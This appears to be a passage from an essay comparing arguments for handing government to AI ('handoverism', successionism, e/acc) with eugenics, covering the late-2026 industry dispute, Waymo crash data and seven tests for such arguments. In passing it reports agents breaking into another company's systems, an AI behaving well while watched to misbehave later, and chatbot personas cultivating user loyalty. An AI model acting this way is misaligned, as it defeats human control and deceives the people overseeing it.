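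The Nazi crimes made open talk of superior and inferior races disreputable in much of the world, probably faster than any argument could have. They did much less to stop officials who called their work welfare or public health. This was also a terrible way to correct a mistake, since hundreds of thousands of people were sterilised or killed first.

Moral argument affected how people later interpreted the science, though it looks the weakest in the short run. Douglass gave his best argument in 1854, and it freed nobody. Paul observes that in the 1920s most people who understood the arithmetic of recessive genes took it as a reason to find the hidden carriers and stop them from having children too. By the 1970s, people had come to believe that the carriers had rights, and those who looked at the same equation thought it obvious that eugenics was futile.

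## How the AI arguments are spreading

Textbooks, course catalogues and medals from state fairs show how far eugenics spread. There is much less evidence about support for AI rule. "Handoverism" reached a wide audience only in November 2026, and most of what outsiders know about its supporters comes from conversations, unnamed sources and a few essays.

### Estimates of support

According to Williams, Teslo estimates that 30–40% of the AI safety community, the people who work on preventing disasters from AI, supports handover, and that support is even higher inside the AI companies. Her essay draws on what people told her in San Francisco, where she had lived for three weeks when she published it. Conversations can show that a view is respectable in some circles, but they are a poor guide to how common it is. If only 20% of the community supported handover, but supporters were twice as likely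 as everyone else to bring it up, a third of the opinions a newcomer heard would be in favour.

The figure also depends on what counts as support. Teslo's lab employee, who expected permanent rule by AI but would have preferred something else, could be counted as a supporter or not. In one survey of people who work on existential risk, a respondent would not count a future as "human disempowerment" if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they exist today no longer existed. A critic of one poll of this community complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain views, asked them to read memos defending those views, and then presented the results as what the field's leaders think.

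There is only anecdotal evidence of support for successionism. Teslo has overheard people say that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them, but she doesn't think the position is common.

Surveys of AI researchers have mostly not covered support for handover. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. A researcher could want that and still favour handover later, once the systems were safe. A 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers included a question about how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. The question combined extinction with disempowerment, which a handoverist would want to keep apart, and did not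 cover whether either would be acceptable.

Williams calls handover extremely unpopular with the general public. He is probably right, but the polls that newspapers cite are about related subjects. Castro mentions a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community and 77% worried that data centres would raise electricity costs, but those answers don't show who people think should govern. An October 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, came closer. In it, 64% of American adults said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. That question was still about whether to build superhuman AI rather than whether to let it govern.

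### The dispute of November 2026

Teslo published her essay on 11 November. Five days later, according to Parekh, the venture capitalist Bill Gurley introduced the word "handoverism" to many more people in a post on X. As with "social Darwinism", many of the people who use the word are critics of the idea, and it can make people who agree about little look like a movement.

On 18 November OpenAI published Ball's Harvard lecture on its website. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, publicly disowned the "silent consensus" that Ball had described. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman had made a similar point earlier that month, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). He said that offering people a cure for cancer in return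 for "all agency and control" would be "a terrible sales pitch".

On 25 November Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reported for the news site Axios that rival executives, who had not named Anthropic, were criticizing what some people saw as Amodei's worldview. Her unnamed sources said that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also cited an old company slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz traces the slide to a 2023 presentation and doubts that it received full corporate approval.

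Mills's evidence about Amodei himself came from public remarks. In February 2026 Amodei told *The New York Times* that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give humans orders, and described a possible future economy in which AIs would distribute resources according to what they thought it made sense to reward in people. Mills notes that Amodei also expects "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if humans decide worse.

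These remarks differ in how much power they would give AIs. Letting software drive a car is delegation as long as people can remove the software. An economy in which AIs decide what everyone gets is much closer to government, though Amodei offered it only as one possibility and said the AIs' judgements could derive from human values. Mills described the view inside Anthropic as surrendering "some decision-making power". Mowshowitz finds this uncharitable, because anyone who uses an AI to write code has already given it some.

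Amodei replied on X the same day, calling the suggestion "absurd" and handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He wrote that AI should answer to legitimate democratic processes. He treated automating particular tasks as a separate question, on which his views were mixed. Axios told Castro that it stood by its report.

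The distinction between governing society and automating tasks is useful, but AI research is hard to classify. It is a task, yet a company that automates it completely lets AIs decide what the next AIs will be like. Amodei wrote that he didn't expect it to be safe for Claude, Anthropic's model, to build successive frontier models entirely by itself, and that "we may want limits". The Straits Times points out that he didn't say where the limits should be or address his earlier remarks. It also cites Anthropic's filing for its stock market flotation, in which the company reported that each version of Claude speeds up work on the next and that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September.

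In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) argues that Amodei can't put democratic legitimacy first while building machines to replace people, because nobody voted for that and nobody would. This objection raises the question of when the public is supposed to consent, which Teslo had asked about handover, but it doesn't show that Amodei wants government by AI.

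Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with Amodei's public statements. Williams, who published his doubts on 5 December, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and says that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. He adds that handover is mainstream in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that has a lot of influence at Anthropic. The beliefs of Amodei's colleagues and friends are better evidence about Anthropic than about him. But if Williams is right about the colleagues, Amodei's sincerity matters less, since he won't make every decision about what Claude is allowed to do.

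### Commercial interests

The companies in this dispute all had money at stake. Anthropic's shares had been trading for less than a week, and Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, notes that they dipped below their flotation price on the day Amodei replied. A company that needs investors, customers and friendly governments has good reason to deny that it wants a machine in charge, whether or not its staff want one.

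Anthropic's rivals had just as much reason to make the accusation. Many people thought Anthropic was ahead in late 2026, and OpenAI and Meta would benefit if the public saw it as the company that had given up on human control. Mowshowitz thinks "top AI executives" in Mills's report is largely code for a line that often comes from OpenAI. Ball works at OpenAI but says he was speaking for himself.

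Amodei accused some rival chief executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeat slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. His criticism has some merit, since Castro observes that Altman's stated position resembles Amodei's, and their companies both sell systems that automate more and more work. But five days later Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Their proposal was much more than a slogan, though it didn't include enforcement. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, another competitor, sided with Amodei against the slogans.

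Mills adds that some AI leaders privately worry that talk of handing decisions over to AI is feeding a public backlash against the technology. That worry would give them a reason to reject the idea publicly even if they believed in it. Actions executives take against their own interests, such as delaying a model, are better evidence of their views than their posts.

### Kulveit's account

In a 2025 essay, Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher in Prague, tried to explain why successionism spreads, largely setting aside whether it is true. In his account, people who build AI generally think of themselves as good and want the future to go well, but many also expect the technology to displace or even kill human beings. This conflict causes discomfort, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance. A story that removes the discomfort has an advantage over other stories because people who adopt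 it feel better, which gives them a reason to keep it.

Successionism, the view that machines are humanity's worthy heirs, very effectively relieves the distress of an engineer who is afraid of endangering his children. It lets him see himself as a hero on the right side of history. Nobody has to design this story. Kulveit thinks that people keep recombining older ideas, such as evolutionary progress and the widening of moral concern, and that the combinations that relieve the most distress are likely to spread, true or not.

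His critics replied that this explains a belief without testing it. Middle-class Victorians had reasons to enjoy phrenology, but those reasons didn't make it false, and Hamilton needed evidence from skulls to show what was wrong with it. The same kind of explanation can also be used against people who fear AI. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that the fear appeals to them partly because it makes them feel they know a momentous secret. Another critic complained that most people interested in how ideas spread hope to find a scientific reason why their opponents are wrong.

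Kulveit answered that many ideas spread because they are useful, like the rule to stop at red lights, whereas successionism doesn't help anyone predict or build anything. He also argued that questions about value and the distant future are so hard that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position, so they tend to pick the ones that suit what they already believe. He said that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he had in mind, and he agreed that the fear of AI catastrophe is a strange and interesting case too.

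This is a fair reply to popular successionism, but it doesn't answer Shiller, a philosopher whose premises need to be addressed whatever attracted him to them. Kulveit's account could be tested. If distress drives the belief, it should be more common among people who build AI than among equally well-informed people who don't. Teslo's impression that support is highest inside the companies fits this prediction, but she was talking about handover, and the companies may hire people who already hold the view.

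One reader of Kulveit's essay compared its subject to death, which some people deny and some call natural or meaningful, but most just accept. The reader expected acceptance to be the most common response to AI too. Teslo's lab employee and Ball's "silent consensus" are better examples of resignation than of enthusiasm.

### Venture capital and e/acc

Effective accelerationism found rich supporters quickly. In October 2023 Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, named Beff Jezos and bayeslord among the "patron saints" of his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, added "e/acc" to his name on social media. In December 2023 Verdon's company, Extropic, announced it had raised $14.1 million in a round led by Kindred Ventures.

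An investor can want faster AI without wanting machines to inherit the world. Andreessen insists in his manifesto that machines work for us, and a firm that owns shares in AI companies gains from quick development and light regulation regardless of its views on entropy. Money invested in Extropic also pays for computer hardware, whereas Mary Harriman paid directly for research meant to support a doctrine. It is unclear whether anyone is funding the case for handing control to machines on a scale similar to Harriman's.

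### What AI systems tell people

AI systems could spread these ideas further than any lecturer, because so many people talk to them. Their makers' published rules mostly discourage handing power to AI. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model not to undermine human oversight of AI and says that giving AIs high-stakes power that people couldn't take back calls for extreme caution. OpenAI says in its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its own models, that humanity should control how AI is used.

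AI models don't always follow their developers' published rules. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models from six developers. They split the rulebooks from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into separate statements, had a model write 20 prompts to test each one, and had models judge the answers. When each company's model judged its own answers by the company's rules, Anthropic scored about 82%, OpenAI 76% and Google 64%. Anthropic's score is equivalent to about 180 failures in 980 prompts.

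Those percentages don't show how often models break the rules in ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts to produce a mix of good and bad answers. Some of the failures were also doubtful. The judges marked models down for explaining how to resuscitate someone, because OpenAI's rule about emergencies called for a disclaimer and generic advice. The study tested models from 2024 and 2025 on obedience to the rules in general, so it doesn't show what a current model would tell a user who asked whether AI should govern. A good test would ask that question in many ways, including late in a long, affectionate conversation.

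Kulveit worries about conversations of that kind. He argues that chatbot personas last longer if they persuade users that they are conscious and deserve loyalty, and that such personas tend to talk about partnership between humans and AI or about cosmic evolution. He says the overall effect is unclear. Even if a model always argued against handover, that would be weak evidence against handover, because the model's maker had trained it to follow a policy and could change that policy.

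### Comparison with eugenics

| Condition that helped eugenics | AI handover and successionism in late 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Patrons | Venture capitalists support e/acc and faster AI | Present for acceleration, unknown for handover |
| Prestige | Some employees of leading companies support handover, but the companies' heads reject it | Partly present |
| Usefulness | AI already does valuable work for companies and governments | Present for delegation |
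| Flattery | Builders can see themselves as heroes, but everyone else learns that they are obsolete | Absent for the public |
| Weak checks | Companies write and test their own models' rules, but rivals and reporters look for faults | Partly present |

Usefulness may matter most, because people can adopt the practice without accepting the argument for it. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon", quoted by Mowshowitz, wrote that it is easy to oppose handing control to AI in principle. But he thinks that betting on AI has been the best predictor of success for decades, so organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to it, whatever they set out to do. Eugenics could spread in a similar way, since an official who wanted to empty an asylum didn't need to care about Mendel's genetics.

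Arguments for handing power to AI are much harder to spread because they don't flatter their audience. Organizers of the Fitter Families contests told farmers that they came from superior stock, but nearly everyone who accepts the case for AI rule has to accept that they shouldn't be in charge themselves.

Many of the people building AI also warn about where it may lead, whereas Davenport and Laughlin never gave such warnings about eugenics. Evan Hubinger, who leads safety work at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Such warnings give the public a reason for caution, but those who issue them haven't necessarily stopped building AI. Teslo told *The New York Times* that some builders want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own.

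Organised opposition also began early. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI, appeared in March, eight months before the Axios report. Its supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. In November Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, cited the Book of Genesis to argue that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". Handover would affect every voter, whereas most of the people eugenicists wanted to sterilise or keep out of the country had little political power.

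British eugenicists needed Parliament to change the law, so their opponents could defeat them in a single vote. A government that wanted to formally hand power to an AI would face a similar obstacle. But a ministry may not need a new law to let an AI draft another regulation or manage another budget, so opponents of a gradual handover might never get the chance to vote it down.

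## Testing an argument for AI authority

An argument's resemblance to eugenics doesn't make it wrong. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a claim because of where it came from, without looking at the reasons for it. Francis Galton worked out the statistics of correlation while studying heredity, and medical researchers use correlation without sharing his views.

A doctrine's origins can still matter. If people believed it because it flattered them, their belief isn't evidence for or against it. The failure of earlier doctrines is also a reason to check a similar one more carefully, but not to reject it before examining it. Nor do those earlier failures count as separate ones, because the doctrines borrowed from one another. Samuel Morton, for example, printed an essay by George Combe, and Charles Davenport took up Galton's eugenics.

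### Where the comparison breaks down

The people whom the older doctrines ranked lowest weren't inferior, whereas an AI may really be more capable than everyone it would govern. The contradictory tables Firmin cited, Boas's measurements of immigrants' heads and Brigham's retraction all undermined a ranking of human groups, but they wouldn't count against the superiority of such an AI. The arguments that still apply don't depend on equal ability. Las Casas argued that rulers need the consent of the people they govern, and Douglass said that human rights had the same basis whatever science found. Estlund asked why expertise should give anyone authority over others, and that question is as hard to answer for a superintelligence as for a human expert such as a dietitian.

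AI also differs from earlier rulers in that people design it. The East India Company trained its officials at its own college in Hertfordshire, but they still arrived in India with careers to make and relatives to look after. Developers have some choice over an AI's goals, so Mill's expectation that any class with enough power will use it for its own benefit may not apply. But their control is incomplete, as OpenAI found in July when its agents broke into another company's systems. Whoever chooses those goals also gains a good deal of power over everyone the AI rules, much as the Company's directors in London set policy for Indians they had never met.

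Some writers instead cast AI as the excluded group. In *The Machine Question* (2012), the philosopher David Gunkel described how moral concern had widened to include foreigners, women and animals, but not machines. Larry Page's charge of speciesism relies on the same idea. The comparison is a fair warning, because slaveholders benefited from thinking little of the people they owned, and a company that sells AI has a similar reason to believe that its product can't suffer. But enslaved people's accounts of what slaveholders did to them were good evidence, while a chatbot's description of its own suffering is much weaker evidence, because the chatbot learned to talk from people who do suffer. The excluded groups also wanted an equal share in government, so their history doesn't support AI rule.

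### Seven questions

The history is most useful as a guide to where such arguments go wrong. Each of these questions comes from a particular failure:

1. What did anyone measure, and does it bear on ruling? Morton's admirers in Charleston went from the size of skulls to a defence of slavery.
2. Where is the value premise? Galton wrote of "more suitable" races as if he had measured suitability.
3. Does "inevitable" mean that nobody can stop it, or that nobody has coordinated to stop it? Officials in Victoria broke up a successful farming community because they expected its people to die out.
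4. Who checks the claim, and who profits from it? Albert Johnson vouched in Congress for the statistics of an expert he had appointed himself.
5. Can the people affected refuse? Carrie Buck's own lawyer worked with the other side.
6. Can they withdraw the grant later? Colonial powers promised self-government to peoples who were ready for it, and largely decided for themselves who was ready.
7. What evidence would make the proponent give the claim up? When immigrants' test scores rose with their years in America, Brigham decided that the earlier immigrants had come from better stock.

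The questions about measurement, values, inevitability and evidence help to show whether an argument is sound, and those about checking, refusal and withdrawal help to show how much harm it could do if it isn't. A bad answer doesn't necessarily refute the argument. For example, Londoners couldn't refuse the sewers that Parliament authorised in 1858, and the sewers saved thousands of lives. Evidence alone can't refute a value, so for a value the last question becomes what the proponent would refuse to sacrifice for it.

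### Waymo's crash record

Supporters of AI authority often start from the self-driving car. As Mills describes their case, once statistics show that autonomous vehicles are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive far less, if at all. By the same logic, people would be foolish, and perhaps wrong, to keep control once AI had proved better at preventing disasters. Mills attributes this argument to Amodei and others. Amodei rejects government by AI, but the argument is worth answering whoever holds it, because the part about cars is strong.

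The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared the driverless taxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google, with human drivers in the same four urban areas between 2021 and 2024. They left out freeways, which the taxis didn't use. According to Smart Cities Dive, the taxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. The taxis had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, according to Carrier Management (2026), while the humans drove about 222 billion miles.

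Counting the crashes fairly was difficult. Waymo had to report almost any contact, including scrapes that most motorists would ignore, while human drivers fail to report many real crashes. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and did not belong to a well-known company. They answered yes or maybe for only 22% of the incidents. These judgements were subjective, but even if the researchers had counted twice as many Waymo crashes, Waymo's crash rate would still have been 37% below the human rate.

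Waymo's own figures cover more driving, 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Over that distance, the company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death (about 3, compared with the 58 expected of average human drivers). The 82% depends partly on raising the human crash rate to account for injury crashes that drivers never reported. Without that correction, it would still be about 74%.

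The choice of comparison group matters more. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), the IIHS study found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and slightly more crashes in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's injury figures show a larger reduction in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%). The two sources count different kinds of crash over different years, but they also compare Waymo with different groups of human drivers. Waymo adjusts its human rates to match the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, whereas the IIHS study used whole urban areas. Central San Francisco is harder to drive in than its suburbs, so the IIHS method may understate Waymo's advantage there.

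Both sources compare the taxis with average human drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones, so the figures don't show that a taxi is safer than a sober, careful driver. They also show little about deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in their data, but the US has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so 50 million miles of ordinary driving would produce less than one death on average.

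### The questions applied to driving

The case for letting Waymo's cars drive does well on most of the seven questions. Crashes per mile measure much of what people want from a driver, and nearly everyone agrees that fewer injuries are better. A surgeon quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* calls the rapid expansion of autonomous vehicles a public health imperative because more than 39,000 Americans died in motor vehicle crashes in a year, an argument that doesn't depend on the change being inevitable.

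Outsiders can check much of the evidence, because federal rules require crash reports and insurers have their own reasons to want accurate figures. But companies don't have to publish their mileage, so Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. A company whose cars crashed often would have less reason to volunteer its mileage, so their result can't be extended to self-driving cars in general. IIHS's president says in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer "on a limited scale".

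A passenger can refuse a driverless taxi and call a human driver, but a pedestrian cannot choose which cars are on the road. Permission to drive can also end quickly. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a car run by Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Teoh and colleagues note that those two crashes were enough to shut down both programmes. If Waymo's cars became more dangerous, the figures would probably show it within months.

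Crash statistics can justify licensing Waymo's taxis, but they aren't enough to show that people should hardly drive at all. Anyone arguing for a ban on human driving would also have to consider people who enjoy driving or live where Waymo doesn't operate.

### From driving to government

A passenger chooses a self-driving car's destination, and crash statistics measure how safely the car gets there. Much of politics is disagreement about which goals to pursue. Members of a council divided over building a bypass through a park may agree about what the road would do to traffic and still want different things. A record of good results doesn't settle whose wishes should count, so the argument for AI authority needs another value premise, which the crash statistics don't provide.

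Driving also gives quick feedback. Everyone involved in a collision knows about it at once, whereas a pension reform may take thirty years to fail, and by then people will disagree about why it failed.

Government also offers far fewer trials. Suppose testers must show that an AI government would cause a catastrophe less than once a century. If catastrophes happen at random at a rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−rn). At one per century, that chance falls to 5% only after about 300 years. Thirty countries could complete 300 years of trials in ten years, but only if their failures were independent. If all thirty used the same model, one flaw could make them all fail at once, and the test would provide little more evidence than ten years in one country.

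Waymo's regulators, the courts and the insurers are independent of the car, but an AI with full control of government would have power over its own regulators. If people kept the regulators independent and able to dismiss the AI, they would be delegating authority rather than handing it over. Citizens also can't call another government as they would another taxi, and after a permanent handover nobody could shut the AI down as Uber's and Cruise's self-driving programmes were shut down.

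The result would also depend on which governments the AI is compared with. It might do better than the average government and still do worse than Denmark's.

A supporter can reply that human government does badly on the same questions, since nobody ran a controlled trial before adopting democracy. That's true, so statistics like Waymo's can't prove that humans govern better either. But democracies have a record covering thousands of country-years, including many failures, and voters have usually been able to remove the people responsible. The supporter might propose letting an AI run a town to start building a similar record. This would provide useful evidence about how well it runs towns, but an AI that planned to misbehave later would also have good reason to run the town well.

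Some public decisions do resemble driving, and the argument works better for them.

| Decision | Agreed goal | Feedback | Trials | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing traffic lights | Mostly | Minutes | Thousands a day | City council |
| Reading breast scans | Yes | Weeks to years | Millions a year | Health regulators |
| Setting interest rates | Often set by law | A year or two | About eight a year | Legislature |
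| Granting bail | Disputed | Only for people released | Many | Appeal courts |
| Going to war | Disputed | Months to years | Few | Often too late |

Breast screening is the best example. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary screening or to screening with AI support. With AI support, doctors found 29% more cancers and had 44% fewer scans to read. Random assignment also made the comparison fairer than any available for Waymo.

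Bail decisions are similarly numerous, but a court learns only whether the people it released came back for trial. Because it never learns what the people it detained would have done, an AI trained on its records could repeat the court's mistakes without anyone noticing. People also disagree about how many harmless defendants a court may lock up to prevent one crime.

War has almost none of the features that make driving easy to assess. According to Mills, Amodei said in February that democracies might one day need weapons that operate without human control, if their enemies used such weapons first. This argument concerns a race between countries, so the relevant question is whether they could agree to stop, which a record of safe driving doesn't help answer.

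A government's delegated decisions may do badly on the seven questions as a whole even when each does well individually. Fortunato observes that Europe's AI Act evaluates models one at a time, much as regulators before the financial crisis examined individual banks rather than the whole system. A government could give AI its traffic lights, scans, benefit checks and budgets, with good statistics for each, until no official knew how to do the work. The question about withdrawal therefore has to cover everything a government has delegated. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety lab, wants the government to get reports on how much of the relevant work AI companies have automated.

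### Three other arguments

Effective accelerationism does worst on these tests. The amount of energy a civilisation captures has no bearing on who should rule it. The movement's founding text presents a value as the "will of the universe", though Verdon has since openly defended persistence as a value. When he says that nobody can stop progress, he is describing at most a race that nobody has coordinated to stop. Other researchers have been able to check the physics, but Verdon runs a hardware company that would gain from faster development. People who want no part in the acceleration couldn't escape or reverse its effects. It is also hard to think of evidence that would change a supporter's mind, because supporters can count whatever survives as fit to survive.

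Scott Alexander's comparison of government with a service provider starts much better. How well a government serves people is relevant to who should rule, and he openly treats this as a value. He also requires that the AI be fully aligned, so evidence that it wasn't would defeat his case. But he leaves people to decide for themselves whether it is aligned, with no agreed way to check, and under the version he calls God they couldn't cancel the service.

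Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AIs limited economic rights does better than either. Their case rests on a model of incentives, which is weaker evidence than a crash record, but they are trying to prevent conflict, not to choose a ruler. They say openly that the aim is human safety. Most people could refuse to do business with an AI, and a legislature could repeal the rights, though this would get harder as AIs acquired more property. If AIs with property and contracts attacked people anyway, the proposal would have failed by its own standard. Its weak point is that it could benefit AI companies, which might welcome a rule that made people sue the AI instead of the company.

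### An argument for human control

The questions would be unfair if only supporters of AI authority did badly on them. Governor Wes Moore argues that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity and not to robots, which supports permanent human control. His argument doesn't depend on measurements or forecasts, and its value premise is explicit, but only people who accept Genesis and read it as he does have reason to agree.

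Moore does worse on checking and evidence. He may want the votes of the people he is trying to persuade, and few of them have a reason to look for flaws because his argument puts their own species in charge. No discovery about how wisely an AI would rule, or how badly humans do, could count against his conclusion. People who would prefer AI rule could still take an AI's advice in their own lives, but they couldn't have the government they wanted. Later generations could reverse a law against AI rule, but they might be unable to reverse a handover to AI.

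A secular version holds that people are entitled to govern themselves even if somebody else would do it better. More people accept that premise, but its supporters also need to say what would change their minds. One test is whether they would still insist on human control if it led to a nuclear war that an AI government would have prevented.

Other arguments for human control are more open to evidence. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, argued that people can and should keep control of AI, and that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to transform the economy over decades, and they tried to make testable predictions. AI's modest effect on employment so far supports them, as Dean Ball's remarks at Harvard suggest. But their claim that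 control needs no breakthroughs is harder to believe after the summer of 2026. Their argument also covers only a world without superintelligence, a concept they consider incoherent as usually described, so it can't support permanent human control.

The table compares the arguments and has separate columns for Waymo's taxis and the extension to government. "Service provider" refers to Alexander's God version, and "human dominion" refers to Moore's argument.

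| Question | Waymo's taxis | Extension to government | e/acc | Service provider | Limited AI rights | Human dominion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Good | Poor | Poor | Good | Fair | Not used |
| Value premise | Good | Poor | Fair | Good | Good | Good |
| Inevitability | Not used | Not used | Poor | Not used | Not used | Not used |
| Checks and profit | Fair | Poor | Fair | Poor | Fair | Poor |
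| Refusal | Fair | Poor | Poor | Poor | Good | Fair |
| Withdrawal | Good | Poor | Poor | Poor | Fair | Fair |
| Evidence | Good | Fair | Poor | Good | Good | Poor |

The extension to government gets "fair" for evidence. Anyone who argues from results should drop the argument if the results are bad, but its supporters haven't said which results would count or over what period.

Adding up the marks would be misleading, because some weaknesses are easier to repair than others. Alexander could add an independent examiner and a regular vote on whether to keep the AI. His proposal would then be a kind of delegation, and if the vote really could remove the AI, most of its poor marks would improve. The same additions would help e/acc much less, because its supporters would still have to explain why capturing more energy is worth wanting.
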